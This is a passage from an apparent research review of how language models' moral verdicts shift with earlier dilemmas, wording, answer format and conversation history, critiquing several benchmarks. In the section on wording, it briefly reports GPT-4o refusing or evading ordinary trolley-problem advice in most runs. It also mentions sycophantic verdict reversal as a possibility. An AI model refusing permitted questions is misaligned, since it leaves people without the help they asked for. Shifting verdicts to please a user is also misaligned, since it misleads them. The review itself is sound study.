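When the two reasons come in separate messages, the model gives provisional advice after the first, and that advice is in the conversation when the second arrives. A model strongly attached to its earlier answer should give more weight to the first reason, but all four models tended to give more weight to the second. This is some evidence against a general tendency to stick with earlier advice, but it's weak evidence about carryover. The second reason is a new argument about the same dilemma, and a user who raises it may seem to be asking for different advice, as Tennant and colleagues mention.

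They also tested openly stated views. In a scripted first reply, the model asked what the user thought, and the user answered "I think I should" or "I think I should not". Judgments by GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models moved towards the user's view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2–6.5% of the scale. Claude's did not detectably shift. By comparison, a relevant new fact, such as a sudden deadline, moved average judgments on the everyday dilemmas by as much as 0.66 points. Even so, if the user in a carryover experiment comments on the first verdict before presenting the second case, that comment would add its own influence.

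### How many of the flips are chance

A flip rate of 13–22% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a model changes its verdict when the same script is run again, and Tennant and colleagues did not measure this. Their design had two orders, two ways of spreading the reasons, three versions of the user's view and five versions of what the user added later. Across 200 dilemmas and four models, these combinations account for exactly 48,000 runs, so each model went through each script once. They set the temperature to 0, which still leaves some randomness, and fixed one random seed per model. They say that cost kept them from running more.

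By the earlier formula for chance disagreement, a model that gave its usual advice in 93% of runs would flip 13% of the time with no change to the script, and one that gave it in 87% of runs would flip 22% of the time. Chance alone would produce the 10–24% range for spreading the reasons if models gave their usual advice in about 95% to 86% of runs. The models may well have been steadier than this at temperature 0, in which case the script caused most of the flips, but nobody can tell without repeated runs.

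Exact repeats at temperature 0 would not fully measure how easily a model's verdicts change either. The software then picks the most probable token every time, so a model that is almost evenly balanced between two verdicts can give the same advice on every repeat and change it after any edit, even a meaningless one. A better baseline is an edit that should make no difference. In Tennant and colleagues' data, some pairs of conversations differ only in whether the user's added remark is in capital letters. Average judgments were almost identical in these pairs. The share of individual verdicts that changed between them would be a useful estimate of the noise in the other flip rates.

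The averages are more trustworthy than the flip rates. Random flips go in both directions and tend to cancel out over many dilemmas, while the recency effect went in the same direction in all four models. The largest shifts in single cases, up to 1.5 points after the user stated a view, are weaker evidence, because the most extreme of thousands of comparisons will be large partly by chance.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports a baseline for how often a model's verdict changes when it judges the same case again. The paper uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four older models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) each assigned blame in every unaltered post three times. A model's verdicts on the same post differed in 4–13% of cases.

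Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. That is within the range of the models' disagreement with themselves, so the edits may have had almost no effect. Retelling the post from another point of view flipped 24.3%, which is clearly more than noise. Edits flipped more verdicts on posts where a model's repeated answers varied more, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.71 depending on the model. The flip rate in a carryover study therefore depends heavily on how many contested dilemmas it includes.

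### Wording, answer format and date

The wording of the question can matter more than any of this. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) replicated an experiment by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), who had found OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person for five. They had named the trolley problem without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no along with the number of deaths. Himmelreich gave the same prompt to four OpenAI models and also tried several variants, including one asking whether the action was "morally permissible". The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers out of 100 for each wording.

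| Model | Switch, "Should I" | Switch, "permissible" | Push, "Should I" | Push, "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 7 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 2 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 97 | 5 | 9 |

GPT-4o supported throwing the switch in 14% of conversations, opposed it in 17%, and refused or gave no clear answer in the other 69%. Himmelreich attributes the low support to safety refusals triggered by requests for advice, and the 99% under the other wording supports this explanation. GPT-4o's support also rose to 100% when the prompt described the scenario in full but still asked "Should I".

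The jump from 7% to 92% in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the push is harder to interpret. Someone can think an action is permissible and still not advise it, so the two answers need not conflict. But this model also answered "yes" to the switch question when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", which suggests that its answers sometimes depend little on the case.

A change in refusals alone can look like a carryover effect. If an earlier dilemma stopped GPT-4o from refusing but left the balance between its clear answers unchanged, approval of the switch would rise from 14% to about 45% (14 of the 31 clear answers), even though the model's moral view had not changed. A carryover study should therefore report refusals and unclear answers separately. Few of the combinations in the table leave room for a change in either direction. Of the eight cells for the push, only o3-mini's 53%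 is near the middle.

Himmelreich also found by accident that the model's answers changed over time. On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original switch question in 30% of 1,000 conversations. Nine days later, the same version of the model answered "yes" in 14% of 100 conversations with an identical prompt. The 95% interval for this drop runs from about 9 to 24 points, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain it. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filtering, which operates outside the model, but can't rule out other changes on the company's servers. If an experimenter had run the conversations without an earlier case on the first date and those with one on the second, the result would have looked like carryover of −16 points. Alternating the two conditions within the same session avoids this problem.

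Verdicts also vary with the answer format. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* compares ways of asking for the verdict, using 1,200 posts and edited versions of posts. When two prompts both asked for a verdict and an explanation but in different formats, for example with the explanation first, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. When the comparison included a third protocol, free-form advice with no instructions, only 35.7% of verdicts matched across all three.

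The disagreement of about 32% between structured formats is not directly comparable with the 4–13% self-disagreement, because the smaller sample used to compare formats has equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. This gives extra weight to cases in which nobody is at fault, which flip most easily. Part of the mismatch with free advice also comes from the scoring. A model sorted the advice into five categories, a task on which two human annotators agreed for only 66% of a sample, though they agreed for 89% when they decided only whether the narrator was to blame. Even with a generous allowance for both problems, an experimenter who asks for a bare verdict in the fresh context and an explained one in the longer conversation is changing the answer format as well as the conversation history.

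### Answer words and moral judgments

Models also often give the same yes or no answer when asked whether they approve of an action and, separately, whether they oppose it (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) investigated whether such shifts reflect the answer label or the moral judgment. He made 1.35 million single-question calls to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, some at several reasoning settings. Each of his 20 dilemmas is a choice between an action with better overall consequences and one that follows a moral rule.

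Huang's method starts with a pair of questions about the same dilemma. In one, "yes" favours the course with better consequences, and in the other, "no" does. If the model favours that course with probability p₊ in the "yes" version and p₋ in the "no" version, then:

Stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

Pull of the answer = p₊ − p₋

If the probabilities were 0.30 and 0.90, for example, the stance would be 0.20 and the pull −0.60. Such a model leans slightly toward the better consequences but strongly toward answering "no". An experimenter who asked only the "yes" version would conclude that the model rejects the better consequences.

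Huang also swapped the printed order of "yes" and "no" to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the total effect when "yes" came first was −0.91, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The word accounted for −0.70 and the position for −0.21. The shift in this model came almost entirely from the answer's wording and position.

Some newer models behaved differently. Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and varied which label stood for which verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning still preferred the affirmative verdict. It was more likely to approve when asked whether it approved, and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. This preference was +0.42 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58). The model's total pull on the ordinary yes or no questions was only −0.08, perhaps because an aversion to the word "yes" offset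 the preference for affirming. The model would therefore have appeared unbiased in a test that only reversed the question.

Neither kind of pull is a moral view, so Huang measured the models' moral stances without yes or no answers. He had the models rate both courses of action on numerical scales with varying wordings and directions. For a typical model, the stance on a dilemma varied between equivalent versions by about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. He also let models state a decision in their own words and had two other models classify it. The two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the resulting stances correlated at about 0.87 with the ratings. These models' moral stances are thus fairly stable across formats, and much of the instability in their yes or no verdicts comes from the format.

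Reasoning weakened some of these pulls but didn't remove all of them. Sonnet 4.5's total pull shrank by 0.70 with substantial reasoning, and Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest effort Huang tested. But models don't always reason when asked to. At the low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of calls.

This partly supports reversing the answer labels in half of the later questions as a control when measuring carryover. Averaging approval across the two halves cancels out a preference for affirming as well as a preference for the word "yes", so neither biases the estimate of moral carryover. But the remaining difference between the halves can't be attributed to the word alone. If a model affirms one statement and then the next, only neutral labels can show whether it is repeating a word or a habit of affirming.

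The effect of the pull also depends on how contested the dilemma is. Huang models the probability of a verdict as a logistic function of (θ ± m)/s, where θ is the stance from the ratings, m is the strength of the pull and s determines how gradually the verdict changes with the stance. With invented values of m = 0.1 and s = 0.2, reversing the question moves approval between 38% and 62% when the stance is 0, but only between 97% and 99% when it is 0.8. Carryover is easiest to detect on contested dilemmas, but a small mismatch in format also distorts those verdicts the most.

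### Consistent verdicts without carryover

*Do large language models rank moral values?* finds that models choose consistently between moral wrongs even across prompts that have no shared history. A model that judges several similar cases the same way in one conversation therefore may not be keeping to its earlier answers. The paper uses seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness, which make 21 pairs. For each pair, the model gets a separate prompt and chooses which wrong is morally worse. One choice is between a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats and a US ambassador who jokes abroad about the stupidity of Americans.

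These choices fit a single ranking only if they are transitive, meaning that if the first wrong is worse than the second and the second is worse than the third, then the first is also worse than the third. Of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of choice across the 21 pairs, only 5,040 (0.24%) are transitive. The experiment produced 60 sets of choices, one for each combination of five models, six levels of severity and two orders of the options. Random choices would produce about 0.14 transitive sets on average, but 36 of the 60 sets were transitive. Only eight sets were transitive with every choice made at a probability of at least 90%, so most of the rankings were weak.

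No model had access to its earlier choices, so carryover cannot explain any of the 36. Huang likewise argues that agreement among his ratings must come from a stable disposition of the model, since separate calls can't affect each other. But that disposition need not be moral. Reversing the order of the two options changed either the ranking or the particular violations of transitivity in 26 of 30 comparisons.

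In one set, Llama 4 ranked the wrongs, from worst to least bad, as violations of sanctity, physical care, liberty, fairness, authority, emotional care and loyalty. With the options reversed, the ranking was loyalty, authority, emotional care, fairness, liberty, physical care and sanctity. Every pair except authority and emotional care switched order, so Llama 4 chose the option in the same position both times in 20 of the 21 pairs. Both sets count as transitive. A model that always picked the first option would also produce a perfect ranking if the pairs came from one fixed list, and the ranking would be the order of that list.

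GPT-5.2, tested with reasoning switched off, is a better example of stable moral choices. Its choices were transitive in 10 of 12 sets, six of them at the 90% threshold, and the results were identical in both orders at three of the six severity levels.

Agreement between verdicts in one conversation therefore needs its own baseline. Suppose a model approves of the switch in 95% of fresh contexts, and of a second, similar case in 95% as well. Separate answers to the two cases will agree in 90.5% of pairs (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). If the verdicts also agree about 90% of the time when both cases are in the same conversation, their agreement is no evidence of carryover. A rate of 98% would be evidence, provided the wording, format and order of the options were the same in both conditions. As with the verdict effect, the experimenter has to make this comparison within each pair of dilemmas.

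Inconsistent verdicts in one conversation don't rule out carryover either, since the model might contradict itself even more often in separate prompts. The ranking experiment could test for carryover by having a model make all 21 choices in one conversation. If those choices fitted a single ranking more often than choices made in separate prompts, the increase would be due to the shared history.

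## Dilemma sequences in which the model's earlier choices stay in view

Each conversation in the experiments above contained a single dilemma. The designs closest to ordinary use take a model through several decisions and keep its earlier choices in the text. Such experiments are rare, and *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) describes the effects of earlier moral behaviour in language models as understudied. The largest is *The Staircase of Ethics* by Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in which nine models made choices in 3,302 stories of five dilemmas each. The models are from GPT-4o's generation and include GPT-4o itself, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B.

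### Five decisions about a wallet

GPT-4o wrote the stories from a collection of everyday moral norms. Wu and colleagues instructed it to present a basic conflict between two values at step 1, change social roles, power or culture at steps 2–4, and introduce urgency or a crisis at step 5. They then filtered 5,000 stories by hand to get the final set. In the example they print in full, someone who is short of money finds a wallet in a park.

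| Step | Situation | Choice A | Choice B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The wallet is full of cash and contains an ID card | Keep the money | Try to return the wallet |
| 2 | A stranger demands the wallet and promises to return it | Hand it over | Refuse and return it yourself |
| 3 | The apparent owner needs the cash for a child's treatment, but the name on the ID doesn't match | Hand it over | Refuse until you can confirm the story |
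| 4 | The same person threatens to hurt you | Hand it over | Stand your ground |
| 5 | A police officer demands the wallet, and the other person accuses you of theft | Hand it to the police | Refuse |

At step 1 the model gets only the first situation. From step 2 on, the prompt begins with the earlier situations and the model's choices, followed by the new situation and its two options. It includes an instruction to choose "considering all the previous steps and the overall context" and to answer with only the letter A or B.

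Because the visible answer is one letter, no stated reason passes to the next step, which removes one possible cause of carryover. The facts, the choice and the role of the person holding the wallet all remain. The letters are a particular problem in this story. From step 2 onwards, A always means giving up the wallet and B always means keeping it, so a model that answers B four times in a row could be following a principle or repeating a letter.

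The prompt tells the model to consider all the previous steps, which makes the design less like an ordinary conversation. A user who asks about the switch and then the footbridge doesn't usually tell the model to take its switch verdict into account. If a model's five choices fit together, this instruction may be part of the reason. The prompt also presents the earlier choices as a recap rather than as the model's own turns in a conversation. They still count as own history because the model made them, but it may respond differently to a recap.

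The story also follows one path whatever the model chooses. Step 3 begins with "you" deciding to find the owner, which assumes choice B at step 2. Step 4 opens with "You refuse to hand over the wallet". A model that chose to hand it over at step 3 therefore gets a recap of that choice, followed by a supplied story in which it refused. Step 4 keeps this opening when the model gets it alone, so even the isolated version contains some earlier conduct. Making the story follow the model's choices would take much more work, because four earlier choices with two options each lead to 16 possible versions of step 5.

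### What changes between step 1 and step 5

To study values, Wu and colleagues had three language models label each option with one of six values from moral foundations theory in psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. They kept a label if at least two models assigned it. Graduate students checked a sample of these labels and judged 80.3% appropriate. A tested model's preference score for a value is the share of times it picked the option with that value when one was available, rescaled to run from −0.5 to +0.5.

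Most preferences kept their direction over the five steps but changed in strength. Gemini's score for fairness rose from +0.026 to +0.182, and GPT-4o's score for liberty rose from −0.232 to −0.164. If the rescaling simply subtracts one half, Gemini picked the fairness option about 53% of the time at step 1 and 68% at step 5, and GPT-4o picked the liberty option about 27% and 34% of the time. Care stayed between +0.13 and +0.24 in all nine models. Claude's score for sanctity changed direction, falling from +0.02 to −0.083, although Wu and colleagues write that every model kept the direction of every preference.

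The dilemmas at step 5 are harsher by design than those at step 1, so these changes are not evidence of carryover. Researchers who rated a sample of the stories gave them 4.68 out of 5 for how well the conflict escalates. A model with no access to its earlier choices could show the same rise in fairness. Computing the scores for isolated steps as well would test this, but the published scores come from the sequence.

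In a side experiment, Wu and colleagues compared stories of three, five and seven steps on 100 samples. At step 1, GPT-4o's loyalty score was −0.020 in the three-step stories, −0.223 in the five-step stories and −0.227 in the seven-step stories. Step 1 has no earlier choice, so carryover can't have produced this gap of 0.2. The gap is larger than Gemini's whole rise on fairness, although with so few stories much of it could be chance.

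Carryover could also show up in how the nine models rank on a value. If a model's earlier choices increasingly held it to one course, the ranking should become more stable as the story goes on. The correlation between rankings at neighbouring steps does rise for loyalty, from 0.27 at the start to 0.86 at the end, but for authority it falls from 0.93 to 0.37. The content of the steps could explain either trend.

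Wu and colleagues conclude more broadly that the models imitate statistical patterns in context and lack stable moral principles, because their preferences between values are not transitive. Some of the evidence doesn't support this. DeepSeek-V3, for example, picks care over sanctity 59% of the time, sanctity over fairness 57% of the time and care over fairness 52% of the time, which fits a single ranking. The results for a second list of values include real cycles. Claude, for instance, favours self-direction over conformity, conformity over stimulation, and stimulation over self-direction. But each of these rates comes from a different set of dilemmas, so the cycle may come from the particular stories used for each pair. There is also no comparison with isolated steps that would connect the cycles to the model's earlier choices.

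### The same step alone and in sequence

Only a comparison of the same step in different contexts can provide evidence about carryover. Wu and colleagues gave the model each step alone, the steps in sequence with its earlier choices, or all five steps at once. Their May 2025 preprint compares these settings in words. It describes choices on isolated steps as short-term and centred on care, and choices on all five at once as rigid adherence to a single principle. Wu and colleagues prefer the sequence, which supposedly combined coherence with adaptation.

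Wu and colleagues' November 2025 version adds figures for three of the nine models. The table shows how often a model made the same choice in two settings, with Cohen's kappa in brackets. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Model | Sequence and alone | All at once and alone | Sequence and all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 66.1% (0.32) | 64.9% (0.30) | 87.6% (0.75) |
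| Mistral | 59.6% (0.18) | 59.2% (0.17) | 90.4% (0.80) |
| LLaMA | 59.6% (0.18) | 59.9% (0.17) | 88.9% (0.77) |

Putting a step in its sequence changed 34% of Gemini's choices and 40% of the other two models' choices. Those are large shares, since two unrelated sets of evenly split answers would differ 50% of the time. The figures also don't fit the preprint's description very well. If the sequence and the all-at-once setting lead to the same choice about nine times in ten, it is hard to see how one could produce rigid reasoning and the other adaptive reasoning.

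Wu and colleagues report no repeat-run baseline, but their table gives a rough limit on how much disagreement chance could cause. When two settings produce independent answers, they disagree at least as often as the average of their repeat-run baselines, because any real difference between them only adds disagreement. The sequence and all-at-once settings disagree in 10–12% of choices, so their baselines average no more than that. If the isolated steps were about as repeatable, chance would explain at most 10–12 points of the 34–40. They may be less repeatable, since a fragment of a story leaves more open, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

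The low agreement for Mistral and LLaMA is also strange because step 1 has no history, so the two settings should produce nearly the same answers there. Wu and colleagues do not break the figures down by step. If the figures include step 1 and all its answers match, agreement on the other four steps must be (5 × 59.6 − 100) / 4, or 49.5%. A model's choice on an isolated step would then be almost no help in predicting its choice on the same step in sequence. Before attributing so large a gap to moral reasoning, researchers would want to rule out simpler explanations, such as a preference for one of the two letters that is stronger in one setting.

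If the gap is real, the model's earlier choices are only one possible cause. In the wallet story, the name on the ID failed to match, which is a good reason not to give in to the threat, but a model that gets step 4 alone doesn't know this. Reading the earlier facts could change its choice even if it had never made a decision about them. The instruction to consider previous steps could also affect its choice. Because the comparison counts matching choices, it doesn't show whether later choices moved towards the earlier ones or away from them.

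The all-at-once setting might have helped to separate the effect of the story's facts from that of the model's own choices, but Wu and colleagues describe it only as presenting all five dilemmas together. If the model answered each step without its earlier answers in the text, the high agreement with the sequence would suggest that the story accounts for most of the gap and the model's choices for little of it. If it wrote all five answers in one reply, it could also see its earlier answers, so the agreement can't show whether they influenced later ones. In either case, a model that gets the whole story can read at step 4 that "you" refused to hand over the wallet while it is still deciding what to do at step 3.

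Small changes to the sequence prompt would have answered the question more directly. Deleting the earlier choices from the recap but keeping the situations would measure how the facts alone affect later choices. Changing one earlier choice from A to B, much as Armstrong changes one token in his pairs of questions, would isolate the effect of that choice. Each of the 3,302 stories has four later steps, so this would give 13,208 comparisons per model.

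### Money and another person's pain

In *TPvG*, Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026) also compared single decisions with sequences. They adapted a laboratory experiment called Pain-versus-Gain, in which people could keep money or spend it to weaken the electric shocks another person received. Eleven models made the same kind of decision in text, under five conditions.

In two conditions, the model makes a single decision. Scenario describes the situation briefly, and Enriched adds detail. In the other three, the model makes a series of decisions. Trial-by-Trial is the plainest of these, and Near-Real places the decisions in a more lifelike setting. Real adds feedback by describing how the other person's hand moves, with eleven levels for shocks of increasing strength. The table gives the average amount of money kept, in pounds, so higher numbers mean more harm to the other person. It leaves out Enriched,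 where Llama3.1-8B kept £6.00 and every other model kept nothing. It also leaves out Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen-Max, which kept nothing in any condition but still count towards the averages in the last row.

| Model | Scenario | Trial-by-Trial | Near-Real | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.00 | 13.23 | 14.03 | 12.40 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4.00 | 13.23 | 13.37 | 14.49 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.00 | 3.20 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
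| Centaur-70B | 0.00 | 4.75 | 2.97 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 10.83 | 10.26 | 9.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 9.04 | 9.40 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 8.14 | 10.00 | 3.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.00 | 7.65 | 8.97 | 6.10 |
| All models | 0.36 | 7.28 | 7.31 | 4.86 |

Nine of the eleven models kept significantly more money in Trial-by-Trial than in Scenario, and the average amount kept rose by £6.92. The question changed along with the number of decisions, so this increase may not be a moral slide, in which a model keeps more money after seeing that it has already kept a little. The question in the single-decision conditions is "What would you choose to do?", while in the sequences it is "How much do you choose to spend this trial?" In the sequences, the models are also told how spending affects the strength of the shock.

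The statistics suggest that the difference in wording matters a great deal. For Llama3.1-8B in Scenario, Zhang and colleagues report a mean of £4.00 and a standard deviation of £8.43. Ten runs would give these figures if two counted as keeping £20 and eight as keeping nothing. The mean and standard deviation for Enriched fit three runs at £20 and seven at nothing. So an answer to the single question seems to have counted as all or nothing, while an answer in the sequences could be any amount in between. Qwen2.5-14B kept exactly £10 in every Trial-by-Trial run, as it would if it spent half the available money each time. A model that is always equally inclined to compromise could score £0 when it has to pick one course of action and £10 when it can name an amount.

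Response format is therefore the best explanation for the jump between single and repeated decisions, and Zhang and colleagues interpret it the same way. Their design can't show whether earlier choices contribute to the jump. To test this, an experimenter could ask a model the spending question once, in a fresh context, with the same explanation of the shocks. The first trial of each sequence is already close to this, because no choice precedes it. If the models keep as much on the first trial as on later ones, their earlier choices can't have caused the jump.

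Feedback most plausibly explains the average drop of £2.46 between Near-Real and Real. The drop was individually significant, in the statistical sense, for Qwen2.5-14B, GPT-4o, Gemma-2-9B and DeepSeek-V3. The effect of feedback is carryover in a broad sense, since the feedback describes the result of the model's earlier choice. It differs from the effect of the choice itself, because the models make repeated choices in both conditions and Real adds only the feedback.

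The size of the drop puts some limit on how strongly a model tends to repeat its earlier choices. In Real, Qwen2.5-14B kept £1.38 in total. If it had started by keeping half the money on each trial, as in Near-Real, and the same amount was at stake every time, it would have reached £1.38 after about 14% of the trials and would have had to change course by then. Either the feedback quickly overcame any tendency to repeat earlier choices, or the model behaved differently from the start.

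Zhang and colleagues measure steadiness within a sequence as the average change in money kept from one trial to the next. A low value could mean either that the model copies its last answer or that it would give the same answer in separate conversations. Feedback made GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B somewhat less steady and left DeepSeek-V3's steadiness almost unchanged.

The comparison with people adds little about carryover. Human participants in the original experiment also kept more money when they made repeated decisions. Among the repeated-decision conditions, they kept the least in Trial-by-Trial and more as the task became more concrete, while the models on average kept the least in Real. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the duty not to harm may become more salient to people in concrete settings, but that should lead them to keep less money, not more. Their introduction also describes the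 human result in reverse. The human figures come from a laboratory experiment with real consequences, and Zhang and colleagues present the comparison as descriptive only.

### Follow-up questions about one dilemma

*TrolleyBench*, a 2025 benchmark, follows a dilemma with clarifying and contradictory yes-or-no questions about it. It covers DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Small, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1-mini, with human answers as a baseline. An Ethical Consistency Index and an entropy-based Inconsistency Score together capture contradictions between answers and variation in the answers. According to the abstract, the models reached "middling levels" of ethical consistency.

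Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. If a model answers "yes" with probability p, the standard formula for the entropy in bits is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a model's yes-or-no answers is 1 bit when it gives each answer half the time, about 0.47 when it gives one answer 90% of the time, and 0 when it always gives the same answer. A benchmark also needs a measure of contradiction, because answers with low entropy can still be inconsistent. Suppose a model answers in every run that throwing the switch is acceptable, then answers "yes" when the user asks whether it is always wrong to cause one death to prevent five. Its answers have zero entropy but contradict each other every time. An index of contradictions would detect this if the researchers have correctly identified which pairs of answers conflict. That is often disputable with moral questions, because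 a clarification may give the model a good reason to change its verdict.

Neither kind of measure can isolate carryover unless the experimenter also asks the follow-up in a fresh context, with the dilemma but without the first verdict, to see whether consistency falls. If the model takes a contradictory follow-up as a sign that the user disagrees, it could reverse its verdict because of sycophancy. A low consistency score would then be a poor measure of how much weight the first verdict had.

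### The trolley cases in both orders

In the best-known order effect in human moral judgment, people approve less of pulling the switch after judging the footbridge case. The obvious way to test for this in a language model is to present the switch case and then the footbridge case in one conversation, reverse the order in another, and compare the verdicts with those from fresh contexts. Searches of preprints, including work from November 2026, found no study that does this, though one may have appeared elsewhere.

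Some studies include parts of the design. Himmelreich tested both trolley cases, but his "reversed order" variant only changes "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" in the instructions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* reverses only the order of two options within a single prompt, with no earlier verdict in view.

Yuan and colleagues list as a limitation of their work on honesty that they evaluated dilemmas in isolation and did not investigate whether responses would shift within a broader sequence. They mention a 1968 finding that people often judge a bad deed less severely when it follows a worse one, a contrast effect. If models behave the same way, a mild dilemma should make a later, harsher one seem worse, and a harsh dilemma should make a later, milder one seem better. The five-step stories can't test both predictions, because they always go from mild to harsh and a continuous story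 can't easily be told in reverse. Separate dilemmas such as the switch and the footbridge can test both because they can come in either order.

A general method for comparing two orders already exists. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) applies a test from research on human surveys to language models. The test concerns the chance that someone gives different answers to two yes or no questions, A and B. It subtracts this chance when B comes first from the same chance when A comes first:

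q = P(answers differ, A first) − P(answers differ, B first)

A mathematical model of question order that uses the mathematics of quantum theory predicts that q is zero, which is called the QQ ("quantum question") equality. Ordinary probability does not require this, because different people answer in each order. A language model that gives the same pair of answers in every conversation, whichever question comes first, satisfies the equality automatically, so the test is informative only when the answers vary.

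The test also can't measure how large carryover is. In the invented example from earlier, the model approves of the switch half the time. It then approves of pushing the man 70% of the time if it approved of the switch and 30% of the time if it disapproved. Its two verdicts therefore differ in 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 30%, of conversations. If the figures are the same with the footbridge first, q is zero, even though the verdict effect is 40 points in both orders.

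The usual analysis of human experiments would also miss this effect, because it averages approval for each case and the shifts cancel out. A trolley experiment on models would therefore have to group the later verdicts by the first verdict before comparing them.

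## Experiments that write earlier moral conduct into the prompt

When a model makes its own choices, as in the five-step stories, the experimenter can't control which choices end up in the later prompts. Writing the earlier conduct into the prompt provides that control. The same model gets the same later dilemma, word for word, after good conduct and after bad conduct, so any difference in its choices beyond sampling noise comes from the history. The experimenter can also test conduct that the model would almost never choose. The design avoids a problem in the human trolley experiments, where people who approved of the first case may have differed from the others from the start.

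The drawback of this method is that the model did not make the earlier choice. It may treat the history as a description of a character, an example of the answer the user wants, or an attempt to influence it.

### What Alex did last week

In *Echoes of Deeds*, Lucio La Cava and Andrea Tagarelli introduce a benchmark called MoralLedger. A typical prompt tells the model "You are Alex" and gives a one-line record of something Alex did last week. The record describes a good deed, a bad deed or something neutral, such as "having an opinion". The model then chooses what to do as Alex. In one item, a utility company has credited Alex with €30 by mistake, and the options are to return all of it, half of it or none.

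The deeds come from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday actions that people have rated as good, neutral or bad. La Cava and Tagarelli selected 120 of each kind, keeping only actions under the person's control that had at least three ratings and 80% agreement. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to develop 120 separate decisions about helping, fairness, honesty and responsibility. The three options in each decision differ in a simple quantity, such as the money returned or the minutes spent helping. Three other models ranked the options, and all three models put the intended best option first in 98 decisions. In the other 22, only Phi-4 disagreed, and the researchers reviewed these by hand.

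They grouped the deeds into sets of one good, one neutral and one bad, and paired each set with three decisions. This gave 360 pairs, of which they kept 120 for the final tests. They read the model's probabilities for the three answer letters, rather than sampling answers, and rescaled them to add up to 1. They ran every prompt three times with the letters rotated, so that a preference for one letter would cancel out. The two scores are the probability of the best option and the log-odds of that probability. The effect of a good deed is the score after a good deed minus the score after a neutral one, averaged over the pairs.

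The table gives the effects on p in percentage points. An asterisk means that the 95% interval excludes zero.

| Model | Good deed instead of neutral | Bad deed instead of neutral | Good deed instead of bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2* | −2.2 | +5.3* |
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7* | −5.6 | +15.4* |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3* | −1.9 | +5.2* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1* | −1.0 | +5.1* |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
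| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 | −1.5 | +2.4* |
| Ministral 8B | +1.8* | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.8 | −0.5 | +4.3 |

The last column is the closest counterpart to the verdict effect, since both conditions contain a morally loaded deed and differ only in whether it is good or bad. The difference averages about 5 points across the eight models and is significant in five of them, in both log-odds and probability. Gemma 2 9B contributes much of that average, and its interval is wide, from 6.8 to 24.6 points.

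La Cava and Tagarelli conclude that good deeds have a larger effect than bad ones. Most estimates fit this, but OLMo 2 7B's do not. No model's probabilities changed significantly after a bad deed, but the intervals are too wide to say much about the difference between good and bad deeds. In Gemma 2 9B, a bad deed could have lowered the probability of the best option by as much as 13.8 points or raised it by as much as 1.5.

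The results could also reflect a change in how the model expects Alex to act, without any change in its view of what Alex ought to do. The prompt casts the model as Alex and ends by asking "Which action will you take?" Someone who did a good deed last week is perhaps a little more likely to return the €30, so a model that plays Alex believably should shift its choices in this direction. Asking whether keeping the money is permissible would test whether the model's moral view had changed too.

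All eight models are small (1 to 9 billion parameters) and old by 2026 standards. Every prompt contains a record of some kind, so the experiment can't compare the models' choices with choices made without one.

### Consistency, licensing and compensation

Research on human moral behaviour describes three ways earlier conduct can affect later choices. People may stay consistent, following good deeds with good ones and bad with bad. They may also feel licensed to be selfish after a good deed, or try to compensate for a bad one by behaving better. Consistency is a form of assimilation, while licensing and compensation are forms of contrast.

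In the table, a good deed raised the probability of the best option in all eight models, which is consistency rather than licensing. The evidence for bad deeds is weaker, with six estimates pointing to consistency and two to compensation. La Cava and Tagarelli mention a compensation-like effect in Ministral, but its interval (−0.1 to +2.0 points) includes zero.

They also report that Qwen 2.5 7B appeared to compensate for Alex's past bad deeds. The experiment started with three neutral deeds in the record and replaced them one at a time with good or bad ones. Additional good deeds kept raising the log-odds of the best option in five models. Bad deeds had little effect in most models, but in Qwen they raised the log-odds.

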